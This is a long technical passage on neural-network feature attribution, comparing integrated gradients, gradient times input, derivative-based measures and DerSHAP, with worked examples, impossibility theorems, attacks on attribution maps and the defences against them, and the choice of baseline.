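With several features, suppose we create a baseline by adding independent noise with mean 0 and variance s² to each feature of the input. If the noise is small and the function is smooth, the derivative hardly changes along such a short line, so IGᵢ is approximately xᵢ − x′ᵢ times the derivative at the input. Over many random baselines, xᵢ − x′ᵢ averages zero and its square averages s². Therefore

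E[IGᵢ²] ≈ s² × (∂F/∂xᵢ)²

where the derivative is the one at the input. For x₁x₂² at (2, 3) with s = 0.1, this gives 0.81 and 1.44, which are the squared derivatives 81 and 144 multiplied by 0.01. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected absolute value of IGᵢ is likewise about 0.8s times the absolute derivative.

We can check the approximation on F(x) = x² with normal noise, where the exact expectation is 4x²s² + 3s⁴. At x = 1 with s = 0.1, the exact value is 0.0403 and the approximation gives 0.04. At x = 0, the approximation gives 0 because the derivative is zero, while the exact value is the small term 3s⁴. In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact as long as the noise doesn't switch any unit on or off.

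Averaging over a dataset as well gives s² times the mean squared derivative. The older global measure is therefore proportional to the mean squared IG from comparing every input with its near neighbours. It misses saturated features because when an input lies well inside a flat region, its near neighbours do too.

If we compare derivatives across features using the same s for each, we treat a change of 0.1 years in age as equivalent to a change of 0.1 dollars in income. If we instead make the noise in each feature proportional to that feature's standard deviation, the limit becomes the squared derivative on normalised inputs, the version that Pizarroso and colleagues recommend.

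### Gradient times input

Practitioners often debug a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. Sundararajan and colleagues regard gradient times input as the natural counterpart for deep networks, with the gradient replacing the coefficients. Gradient times input also equals IG with a zero baseline if we approximate the integral in one step and take the gradient at the input.

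For some functions, this one-step estimate differs from IG only by a constant factor. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying the input by any positive α multiplies the output by α^k:

F(αx) = α^k F(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ shows that the derivative at αx is α^(k−1) times the derivative at x. As in the monomial rule, this factor averages 1/k along the line, so with a zero baseline

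IGᵢ = (1/k) × xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* proves that if multiplying every feature by any α > 0 multiplies the output by αᵏ, with k at least 1, then the IG scores from a zero baseline equal gradient times input divided by k. This extends an earlier observation by Ancona and colleagues about linear models. For example, multiplying both features in x₁x₂² by α multiplies the output by α³, so k = 3. At (2, 3), gradient times input gives 2 × 9 = 18 for x₁ and 3 × 12 = 36 for x₂. Dividing by 3 gives the IG scores, 6 and 12. Gradient times input has the right proportions, but its total of 54 is three times the output of 18.

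A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous of degree k = 1. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies every weighted sum by the same number, and ReLUs, max pooling and average pooling preserve that factor. For the network's logits, IG with a zero baseline therefore exactly equals gradient times input and requires only one gradient. This does not hold for probabilities, because the softmax is not homogeneous.

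The shortcut works because, with k = 1, the output of such a network is proportional to α on the line from zero to the input. The derivative along the line is therefore constant, so the network cannot saturate there. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) flattens only because of its two added constants. DeepLIFT also agrees with gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. Every unit is 0 at the zero baseline, so DeepLIFT's ratio for a ReLU is ReLU(z)/z, which equals the derivative for any non-zero z.

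Most networks have biases, and for these networks gradient times input and IG give very different results. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* trained three image classifiers with and without biases and measured the average relative difference between the two methods. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Difference, with biases | Difference, without | Top-5 accuracy, with | Top-5 accuracy, without |
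|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The small differences that remain without biases come from approximating the integral. Removing the biases reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, but the paper advises testing this on each model first. A network without biases must also output zero for a zero input, which does not suit every task.

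The saving in computation matters most when attributions are part of training, for example when the objective penalises reliance on an unwanted feature, because training then requires computing attributions at every step. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* cites a thirty-fold increase in training time when Liu and Avci used IG this way.

### Units and zero points

Suppose a model calculates the price of cable at 3 dollars per metre, and a customer orders 2 metres. The derivative is 3, and with a baseline of zero, IG is 2 × 3 = 6 dollars. If we measure the cable in centimetres, the derivative falls to 0.03 and the squared derivative falls from 9 to 0.0009. IG is still 200 × 0.03 = 6 dollars, because the feature's change from the baseline grows by the same factor as the derivative shrinks.

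Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's affine scale invariance axiom also covers changes of zero point, and gradient times input fails this part. If a model outputs the temperature in Celsius, gradient times input at 20 °C is 20 when the input is also in Celsius. When the input is in Fahrenheit, its value is 68 and the derivative is 5/9, so the score is 37.8. IG from a baseline of 10 °C is 10 on both scales, provided we convert the baseline to 50 °F.

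*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) points out that this kind of shift doesn't affect plain gradients, while the results of methods that use a reference depend on which one we choose. Leaving the baseline at 0 in both scales would change IG from 20 to 37.8, because 0 °F is colder than 0 °C. The same problem can arise with images. If an analyst subtracts the average colour from every image but leaves the baseline at zero, the baseline becomes that average colour instead of black.

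### Adding models together

Squaring the derivative breaks linearity. The model F(x) = x has a squared derivative of 1, so the scores for two copies sum to 2, but the combined model 2x has a squared derivative of 4. Absolute derivatives add correctly in this case but not for x and −x, whose scores sum to 2 even though the combined model is constant and has a score of 0. In both cases, the IG scores for the separate models sum to the IG score for the combined model.

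The same problem arises in ensembles. If two networks have slopes of 1 and −1 in a feature, their averaged output does not depend on it, but the average of their squared derivatives is 1. To get a derivative score for the ensemble, an analyst must differentiate the averaged output.

The table compares the measures at a single input:

| | Absolute derivative | Squared derivative | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
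|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | no | no | yes | yes |
| Units | output per unit of input | output per unit of input, squared | output | output |
| Completeness | no | no | only in special cases | yes |
| Linearity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Dummy axiom | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sensitivity axiom | no | no | no | yes |
| Baseline | none | none | zero, implicitly | chosen by the analyst |
| Gradients needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | usually 20 to 300, sometimes more |

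Sarpong and Commey's comparison differs from this one in places. They mark derivative maps as linear, which is true of signed derivatives but not of absolute ones. They mark the sensitivity axiom as conditional for gradient times input, but the method violates the axiom on functions such as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). They also state that gradient times input is complete only for linear models. It is complete against a zero baseline whenever F(x) − F(0) is homogeneous of degree 1, and a ReLU network without biases meets this condition without being linear.

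### From one input to a dataset

Local IG scores can also be averaged into global ones, but positive and negative scores may cancel. In a linear model with the average input as baseline, each feature's IG is its coefficient times its difference from its average, so every feature's mean score over the dataset is zero. Analysts therefore average |IGᵢ| or IGᵢ². As with derivatives, squaring gives more weight to features that matter greatly in a few cases.

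Mean squared IG reflects both how much a feature varies and how steeply the model's output changes with it. In the linear model just described, it equals the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, while the mean squared derivative is just the squared coefficient. A feature that has a large coefficient but hardly varies in the data will rank high by the derivative and low by IG.

If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, IGᵢ is the value of feature i's function at the input minus its value at the baseline. With a fixed baseline and independent features, the variance of IGᵢ over the data divided by the variance of the output is exactly the feature's Sobol' index. For F = x₁ + 0.01·sin(200πx₂), whose features the mean squared derivative ranks wrongly, the variance of the IG scores correctly ranks x₁ first, provided IG is computed at enough points along the line to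 capture the oscillations. The equality with the Sobol' index fails when features interact, because each feature's total Sobol' index includes the whole interaction, while IG divides it among the features.

A single average can also hide subgroups. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) groups inputs with similar attributions and describes which features matter in each group. On synthetic data, the number of inputs in each group varied greatly with the IG baseline. The researchers eventually searched for a baseline with a neutral prediction, and using it gave two groups. Averaging over many inputs therefore doesn't remove the effect of the baseline.

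### What DerSHAP adds

DerSHAP, a measure by Duan and Ökten, is a Shapley value based on derivatives. The value of a set of features is the sum of their mean squared derivatives plus, for each pair in the set, the absolute value of the pair's off-diagonal entry in the average gradient outer product. The Shapley value splits each pair term equally between the two features. For x₁x₂² at the point (2, 3), the pair term is 108, so the scores are 81 + 54 = 135 and 144 + 54 = 198. IG also corresponds to a Shapley value, for infinitely many small players, but it divides the change in output, which is 18 here. DerSHAP divides 333, a sum of products of slopes, so its scores are never negative and do not explain the output.

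The pair terms also make one feature's score depend on another feature's units. If we measure x₁ in centimetres instead of metres, its derivative at the same point falls from 9 to 0.09 and the pair term from 108 to 1.08. The score of x₂ then drops from 198 to 144.54, although its squared derivative stays at 144.

DerSHAP's clearest advantage is speed. It took 6.8 seconds on housing data with a support vector model. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values of the prediction by regression, ranked the same two features highest, but it matched DerSHAP's next two only after Duan and Ökten increased its sample from 50 to 490, which took 3.7 hours. DerSHAP is fast because it uses derivatives, so the mean squared derivative alone would also be fast.

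On a gradient boosting model of the same data, the two methods disagreed even with the larger sample. Gradient boosting normally combines decision trees, so its output is a step function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Duan and Ökten estimated derivatives by changing each feature by 10⁻⁶. On a step function, these estimates depend on how many sampled points happen to lie within 10⁻⁶ of a step, so the disagreement is weak evidence against KernelSHAP.

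The pair terms can affect decisions about which features to keep. In an HIV model with 27 parameters, DerSHAP and the activity score agreed on the four most important. But δ₂ had more than 5% of the total by DerSHAP and less than 5% by activity score, and some researchers fix parameters below 5%. Since the pair terms can be large without any interaction, the higher DerSHAP score alone is not a good reason to keep δ₂.

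### Which question each measure answers

Absolute and squared derivatives measure how fast the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Their averages over a dataset describe the model's typical steepness. IG measures how much a feature contributed to one output compared with a baseline, and its averages describe the typical size of those contributions. Gradient times input measures the same thing as IG only when the two are equal, as in a ReLU network with no biases and a zero baseline. In other cases, it is a one-step estimate that can be far off. DerSHAP, like the mean squared derivative, describes steepness over a dataset.

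None of these measures directly shows how much the model's accuracy relies on a feature, because none of them uses the target values. In a well-fitted linear regression, however, the mean squared IG is proportional to that reliance. If the errors are independent of a feature with coefficient w, shuffling that feature raises the mean squared error by 2w² times the feature's variance. This is twice the feature's mean squared IG with the average input as baseline.

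The measures no longer agree when a model has learned something false. Suppose the feature is pure noise, but the model gives it a coefficient of w. The feature's mean squared derivative is w² and its mean squared IG is w² times its variance, so both measures correctly show that it affects the output. Shuffling the feature leaves the expected error on new data unchanged, because it replaces one set of useless values with another. An analyst has to measure the error to find out whether a feature helps the model predict correctly.

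## Mathematical evidence: how attributions and model behaviour can come apart

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Integrated gradients (IG) does not support that reading, as two functions of a single feature show. With baseline 0 and input 1, let

F(x) = x

G(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x from there on

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness x gets an attribution of 1 in both. Integrating the gradient of G gives the same result, since its slope is 3 on the first half of the line and −1 on the second, which averages to 1. At the input, however, F is rising and G is falling. If x is the amount a person has borrowed and the output is her credit score, borrowing a little more would raise her score under F but lower it under G.

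Models can also behave identically near the input and get different attributions. The function that equals x above 0.5 and 5x − 2 below it matches F near the input, but its value at the baseline is −2, so its attribution is 3.

### A theorem about guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that every complete and linear method fails in cases like these if the models can be complex enough.

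In the theorem, an analyst wants to tell apart two ways a model might respond when one feature moves by up to δ in either direction. For example, the output might rise with the feature or fall. She sees the attributions for the input and applies some rule to them, which may involve chance. The rule has a success rate on rising models and a success rate on falling models, and each is the lowest rate over all models in the class that behave that way. The theorem states that

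success rate on rising models + success rate on falling models ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0 = 1. Therefore, no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing. The same is true for any other pair of behaviours, such as responding to the feature and ignoring it.

The theorem covers IG and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on the Shapley value. The only linearity it requires is that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom together imply this condition.

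The first assumption is that the baseline, or part of the distribution of baselines, lies outside the range of changes that interests the analyst. The second is that the class of models contains functions that behave as specified within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions, but linear models cannot. For linear models, the attribution does reveal the response, because dividing a feature's IG score by its change from the baseline gives its coefficient.

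The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. The other features get zero attribution, so by completeness this feature gets F(x) − F(x′), whichever method we use. We can fix the model's behaviour near the input and extend the model to the baseline with a straight line. By choosing the slope of that line, we can give the feature any attribution we like.

Let the baseline be 0, the input 1 and δ = 0.5, and let s be the model's slope below 0.5. The attribution is (s + 1)/2 if the model equals x near the input, and (s − 1)/2 if it equals 2 − x there. Slopes of 1 and 3, respectively, make both attributions 1 and give the functions F and G. Slopes of 19 and 21 make both attributions 10.

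The scores are the same for the rising model and the falling one, so the analyst's rule outputs "falling" with the same probability p for both. It is therefore correct with probability p for the falling model and 1 − p for the rising one. These probabilities sum to 1, so the rule's worst-case success rates over all falling models and all rising models can sum to at most 1.

The theorem limits what attributions can guarantee, but extra knowledge of the model can make some attributions informative. Suppose we know that no slope exceeds 1.5. A function that falls with slope −1 from 0.5 to 1 can then have an attribution of at most 0.25, so an attribution of 1 rules it out. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the theorem still applies when slopes are limited. In this example, an attribution of 0 would fit both a rising and a falling model.

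### Why the gradient works for small changes

For a small step h, the change in output is h times the derivative, plus an error that shrinks faster than h. The gradient therefore reliably predicts the effect of small enough changes in any one differentiable model. In G, the derivative at the input is −1, which gives the exact effect of any decrease down to 0.5. IG stays at 1 however small the change is, because it also depends on G's value at the distant baseline.

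Bilodeau and colleagues state this advantage as a proposition. They claim that for some small δ, we can always use the gradient to tell whether changes of up to δ move the output by more than εδ or by at most half that amount. But they fix δ before the model, and the claim then fails for the class of all ReLU networks. A network could be flat around the input and turn steeply upwards at a distance of δ/2, and its gradient at the input would be zero, like that of a constant function. The claim holds if we choose δ separately for each model, or if every model in the class is nearly linear over some common distance. We can't determine that distance from the gradient alone.

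IG cannot match the gradient here because IG is complete. Srinivas and Fleuret proved in 2019 that a complete attribution cannot depend only on the weights of the linear piece that contains the input, as a ReLU network's gradient does. The scores of a complete attribution must sum to F(x) − F(x′), and this total changes as x moves within the piece.

### How often the sign is wrong

Worst cases might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case. They considered the functions axⁿ − x at the input 1, with n at least 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that, for any complete and linear method, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

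This result depends heavily on the baselines. The proposition requires the average of xⁿ over the baselines to lie between 1/2 and 1, which excludes the usual single baseline of zero. The proof also relies on the baselines averaging to zero, a condition missing from the proposition. No single baseline can meet both conditions, which require a set of baselines with values on both sides of zero.

We can see the difference for n = 2, where the slope at the input is 2a − 1:

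| Baseline | Attribution | Sign wrong when a is between | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 and 0.8, averaged | 0.36a − 1 | 0.5 and 2.78 | 31% |
| 0 | a − 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.36a − 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.56 | 2% |

For a zero baseline, the share rises towards 34% as n grows. Wrong signs can therefore be common even in simple models, but the range of 25% to 50% does not describe ordinary IG. The nearby baseline of 0.8 does best because the average slope over a short line is close to the slope at the input.

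### Experiments on trained networks

Training might favour networks whose attributions do reveal the local response. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tabular (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age), and three contained images (MNIST's handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST's clothing and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs). For each network, they explained 20 test examples using SHAP, IG with two baselines, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME.

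They set two tasks. The recourse task was to tell whether a person should raise or lower a feature to increase the output. They established the answer by moving the feature in 20 steps, up to 10% of its range in each direction, and comparing the average outputs. The attribution rule was to recommend an increase if the feature's score exceeded a threshold. The spurious-feature task was to tell whether the output varied more with the feature than in 80% of comparison cases. The rule for this task used the absolute value of the score. They tried 40 thresholds for each rule and compared the rates of correct and false detections.

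SHAP and IG did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but in many cases they also failed to beat guessing. On images, every method performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, so the gradient at one point was a better guide to their behaviour nearby.

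The recourse rule puts some methods at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to the theorem. One IG baseline used for the tables was each feature's average. In a linear model, a feature with a coefficient of 2 that lies one unit below its average has an IG score of −2, so following the rule may mean lowering the feature, even though raising it would increase the output. Dividing the score by the feature's change from the baseline would recover the coefficient, but the rule omits this step. SHAP has the same problem. The problem disappears when the baseline is each feature's minimum, because the change is then never negative, which may be why this baseline generally did better. The experiment is still evidence against using raw scores as advice, which Bilodeau and colleagues report that others have done.

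The image results are harder to interpret. The tests used a sample of ten individual pixels, and changing one pixel hardly affects a confident prediction. With changes below 1% of the range, the computed output sometimes did not change at all. IG also used only 20 steps, which can leave large errors in the attributions for image networks.

### The reply on behalf of integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a baseline, so a defender of IG can answer that the method was never meant to describe the response near the input. In the opening example, both F and G go from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Since x is the only feature, attributing the whole change to it is correct for both functions. The theorem does not show that IG is bad at attributing the change in output from the baseline to the input.

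This reply is right about the definition, but it doesn't address how people use the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2021), who studied eligibility criteria for cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

The theorem requires features with more than a few values, so it does not apply directly to criteria, which are either in force or not. The inference can still fail, though. Suppose that either of two criteria alone raises an outcome from 0 to 1, but using both leaves it at 0. Adding a criterion first changes the outcome by 1, and adding it second changes it by −1, so its Shapley value, the average of these changes, is 0. But when both criteria are in force, removing either one raises the outcome from 0 to 1.

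To learn how the output responds to a feature, an analyst can change the feature and rerun the network. In the experiments, 20 runs per feature were enough to establish the correct answers. Testing combinations of features takes many more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels of a watermark and a network whose output never changes faster than its input. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether changing the pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits questions about a few named features better than a search through a whole image.

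### Adding the same function to every logit

Plain gradients can also mislead when they explain a classifier's logits. Lerma and Lucas argued for explaining probabilities instead, because networks with identical probabilities can have different logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that logit gradients can be changed arbitrarily without changing the probabilities. For any smooth function h, adding g = h − z_c to every logit turns the logit z_c into h, so its gradient becomes the gradient of h.

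For example, let a two-class network have the logits 2x₁ and 0. Adding 5x₂ to both gives 2x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂. The gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), so x₂ now seems to matter most. IG has the same problem. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, its scores for x₁ and x₂ on that logit also change from (2, 0) to (2, 5). For the probability of the first class, its scores are (0.38, 0) both before and after the addition.

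The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g. Yet the logit gradients of ordinary networks often show recognisable shapes. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a classifier's logits implicitly describe how likely each input is within a class, roughly matching the real data. If so, a recognisable map may reflect what the network has learned about the data as well as how it tells the classes apart.

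An analyst can remove g by explaining the difference between two logits, which in the example is 2x₁ both before and after the change. Explaining the difference also avoids the vanishing gradients that affect probabilities when predictions are confident, but the analyst must choose which class to compare with.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Attributions also vary between networks that predict equally well. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps from electrocardiogram classifiers trained on the same data with different random seeds. The average correlation between the maps was only 0.52, and 0.57 for recognising sinus rhythm, a simple task in which only a few parts of the signal should matter.

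The study relates this variation to implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to networks whose outputs match on every input. Networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions, and then it may be correct for their maps to differ. The variation matters more for someone who wants to learn about the heart, because a pattern that appears with one random seed but not another is weak evidence about the disease.

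In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) present a theorem about such changes. The theorem concerns rankings of features by their importance over a dataset. They call a ranking faithful if it agrees with the model's own importance scores, stable if it is the same for every trained model, and complete if it decides every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in which scores add up to the change in output.

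By the theorem, no ranking can have all three properties if two good models score a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose one model relies more on income and another more on debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so the ranking contradicts one of the models.

This is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the assumption that models disagree. Its practical importance depends on how often they do. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that disagreement is unavoidable when the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike.

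That argument needs more than correlation. If two features are highly correlated but only one affects the outcome, enough data can lead every model to rely on the same one. Correlation also isn't necessary, since two independent features with equal effects may swap places between training runs, usually by small margins. High correlation makes large swaps possible, because a model can shift its reliance from one feature to the other with little loss of accuracy.

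The paper is a preprint dated May 2026, so its results are not yet established. Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This check shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real models meet the assumptions. The paper also wrongly claims that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although IG has both properties.

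Their remedy is to average the importance scores of several independently trained models and report ties. They report that averaging 25 models brings the rate of reversed pairs below 1%. The averages describe what models of this kind tend to learn, so explaining a decision by one deployed model still requires that model's own scores.

### Attacks on attribution maps

Someone who wants to mislead an analyst can search for mismatches between attributions and model behaviour. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) made small changes to images that left the prediction the same but substantially changed the attribution map. In an example from *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the network still correctly recognised a photograph of a windflower after this attack, but the IG maps of the original and altered images shared only one of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. Dombrowski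 and colleagues (2019) went further and altered images so that their maps resembled a picture of the attacker's choice.

Other attacks alter the network instead of the inputs. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained a network further to also produce misleading maps, and its accuracy fell only slightly. Such a change can affect the explanations of many inputs at once.

Anders and colleagues (2020) explained how a network's attribution maps can change completely while its predictions on real data stay the same. Real data usually fill only a small part of the input space, and the network's behaviour elsewhere hardly affects its accuracy. Suppose two features are always equal in the data and the model is F = x₁. Adding 100(x₁ − x₂) doesn't change the output on the data, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (101, −100). With a zero baseline, the IG scores at (1, 1) change in the same way and still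 sum to 1.

A lender could use this to hide a model's reliance on a protected characteristic. If x₁ is that characteristic and x₂ always matches it, the lender can replace F = x₁ with F = x₂. Every real applicant gets the same decision as before, but the attribution moves entirely to x₂. The attribution correctly describes the new formula, which no longer uses x₁, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the decisions no longer depend on the characteristic.

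### Curvature and jumps in integrated gradients

Attacks on the input work because a prediction can stay steady while its gradient changes quickly. The rate at which the gradient changes is the function's curvature, and Dombrowski and colleagues identified high curvature as the source of the weakness. Consider

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01·sin(100x₂)

Moving x₂ from 0 to 0.0314 leaves the output the same, because the sine is zero at both points, but the derivative with respect to x₂ changes from 1 to −1. IG is stable under this particular change because, with a zero baseline, the score of x₂ is 0.01·sin(100x₂), which never exceeds 0.01 in size.

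IG scores can change sharply between nearby inputs, even though IG averages gradients along a line. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that, in networks with ReLU or max units, IG can fail to be Lipschitz in the input, meaning that the change in scores is at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. They used the function |x₁ − x₂| with a zero baseline. At (1, 1.01), the output is 0.01 and the IG scores are −1 and 1.01. At (1, 0.99), the output is also 0.01, but the scores are 1 and −0.99. The inputs are 0.02 apart, but the scores of x₁ differ by 2, and this gap remains if the two values of x₂ move closer to 1 from either side.

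The jump occurs because the kink at x₁ = x₂ passes through the baseline, so the two lines from the baseline lie on opposite sides of the kink for their whole length. In a ReLU network without biases, every kink passes through zero. IG with a zero baseline then equals gradient times input, so it can jump wherever the gradient jumps. In a network with biases, a line usually crosses each kink at a single point. That point shifts gradually as the input moves, and the IG scores change gradually too.

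For smooth networks, Lundstrom and colleagues proved a guarantee. Let M be the largest size of the derivative with respect to feature i, r the range of that feature, and L a limit on how fast the gradient can change per unit of distance. If the input moves by a distance d, then

change in IGᵢ ≤ (M + rL/2) × d

Part of the change comes from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which moves by at most d and multiplies an average derivative of at most M, so it contributes at most Md. The rest comes from the movement of the line. A point at position α moves by αd, so the derivative there changes by at most Lαd. This bound averages Ld/2 over the line, and multiplying it by the feature's change from the baseline gives at most rLd/2. The guarantee is useful only if L is modest, and even a smooth network can bend sharply enough to make L very large.

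### Defences

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed reducing curvature by replacing each ReLU with a softplus unit, (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βa)), when computing the explanation. Here β sets how sharply the unit bends. The curvature of one unit is at most β/4, and its output differs from the ReLU's by at most (ln 2)/β. With β = 10 these limits are 2.5 and 0.07, and with β = 1 they are 0.25 and 0.69. A smaller β makes the map harder to manipulate, but the map is then computed from a function that differs more from the original network.

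Anders and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions in which the data vary. In the example with two equal features, the data lie along the direction (1, 1). Projecting the gradients (1, 0) and (101, −100) onto that direction gives (0.5, 0.5) for both models, which removes the effect of the manipulation. The method requires an estimate of these directions, which is much harder to obtain for photographs than for two equal features.

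Chen and colleagues instead changed the training by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty is based on IG between each training image and a slightly altered copy of it, chosen to make the penalty as large as possible. IG is applied to the training loss itself, so by completeness the signed scores sum to the change in loss between the two images. Penalising this sum would give the standard method of training against attacks on predictions, but large positive and negative scores could cancel. Chen and colleagues therefore penalise the sizes of the scores.

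For a single-layer network, the two penalties are equal under common losses because the worst alteration moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so the scores all have the same sign and don't cancel. In deeper networks, the choice of penalty can matter. Chen and colleagues tested their method on images of digits, clothing, traffic signs and flowers. They report that it consistently made attributions more robust than standard adversarial training, which trains against attacks on predictions, and that accuracy under attack was comparable.

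On the windflower photograph, the maps before and after the attack shared about 60% of their top 1,000 pixels, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary network. When training ended, the penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the optimisation may not have worked fully. These 2019 results use the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, so they do not establish protection against attacks designed with the defence in mind.

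According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Fokkema and colleagues proved in 2022 that attributions which vary continuously with the input can fail to show people how to change a decision. Near some inputs, the right advice switches from raising a feature to lowering it. A continuous score must pass through zero between the two, where it indicates neither change.

Robust training also depends on the trainer being honest. It can protect a hospital from altered scans, but it can't protect a regulator from a lender who has trained a model to produce reassuring attribution maps. To detect this, the regulator would need to run the model on inputs it chooses, including ones where features that normally agree have different values.

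## Other baselines and other paths

Most variants of integrated gradients (IG) respond to a complaint about either the baseline or the path. A feature that equals its baseline gets zero attribution, whatever its role in the prediction. A straight path from a black image to a photograph passes through images unlike the training data, and many researchers suspect that the derivatives there are mostly noise.

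### Features that equal their baseline

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show that IG with a black baseline fails to highlight the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph. They also imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, blood sugar gets zero attribution for a patient whose level is zero, although that level would be fatal.

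A model with two pixels shows how much attributions can depend on the baseline. Let F = x₁(1 − x₂), which is largest when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark. At the input (1, 0), the output is 1. IG attributes all of it to the bright pixel with a black baseline, (0, 0), and to the dark pixel with a white baseline, (1, 1). The output is 0 at both baselines, so both attributions sum to 1 and completeness can't be used to choose between them.

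Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that giving no credit to features that match the baseline is part of what a baseline means, since a missing feature should get none. That defence works only if the baseline value means "missing", and the whale's black skin matches a black baseline even though it is present in the image.

Averaging the black and white results gives each pixel 0.5, which seems fair here. But averaging can also move the blind spot to another value. In a linear model, a feature's average score over several baselines is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average baseline value. Averaging the black and white results is therefore the same as using a mid-grey baseline, which gives mid-grey pixels a score of zero.

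### The constant-shift test

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by changing the first-layer biases to compensate. The second network has the same outputs and gradients on the shifted digits as the first has on the originals, but gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline produced different maps for the two networks.

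For example, suppose the first network computes 2x and the second 2x + 2. A pixel of 0.8 becomes −0.2 after the shift, and both networks output 1.6. With a zero baseline, IG attributes 1.6 to the pixel in the first network and −0.4 in the second, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second.

Kindermans and colleagues also tried a baseline filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset. When they subtracted 1 from every image, this value fell from 0 to −1 as well, and the attribution maps were identical. The maps no longer matched when they added a checkerboard to every image instead of a single number, because the original black image then became a checkerboard, which a uniform baseline cannot match.

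Adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well answers this objection, because IG then stays the same. This follows from the affine scale invariance axiom, which covers any fixed shift of the zero points. The test is therefore evidence against choosing a baseline by its numerical value, not against the IG formula.

It remains a useful warning because, as Sarpong and Commey note, many gradient implementations use an all-zero baseline. Cui and Fan defend that choice for images, arguing that people and models both understand pixel values relative to zero. The shifted network is a counterexample, since it classifies just as well when zero represents white.

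### Blur, noise and Expected Gradients

Sturmfels and colleagues compared four alternatives to a constant colour, using a large ImageNet classifier, Inception V4. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their comparison was mainly visual, and each alternative had a flaw:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to the valid value farthest from its own. No pixel equals its baseline, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the image.
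- A blurred copy removes detail in a way that people find natural. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, so they tend to get little credit.
- Uniform random noise favours no colour, but some pixels will match their random baseline values by chance.
- Gaussian noise centred on the image has the same problem.

Averaging over many random baselines removes the chance matches. But when the baselines are Gaussian noise centred on the image, averaging creates a worse problem. Apart from the effect of clipping values to the valid range, the average baseline equals the image, so every feature of a linear model gets an average score of zero.

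Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed Expected Gradients, which usually takes its baselines from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)]

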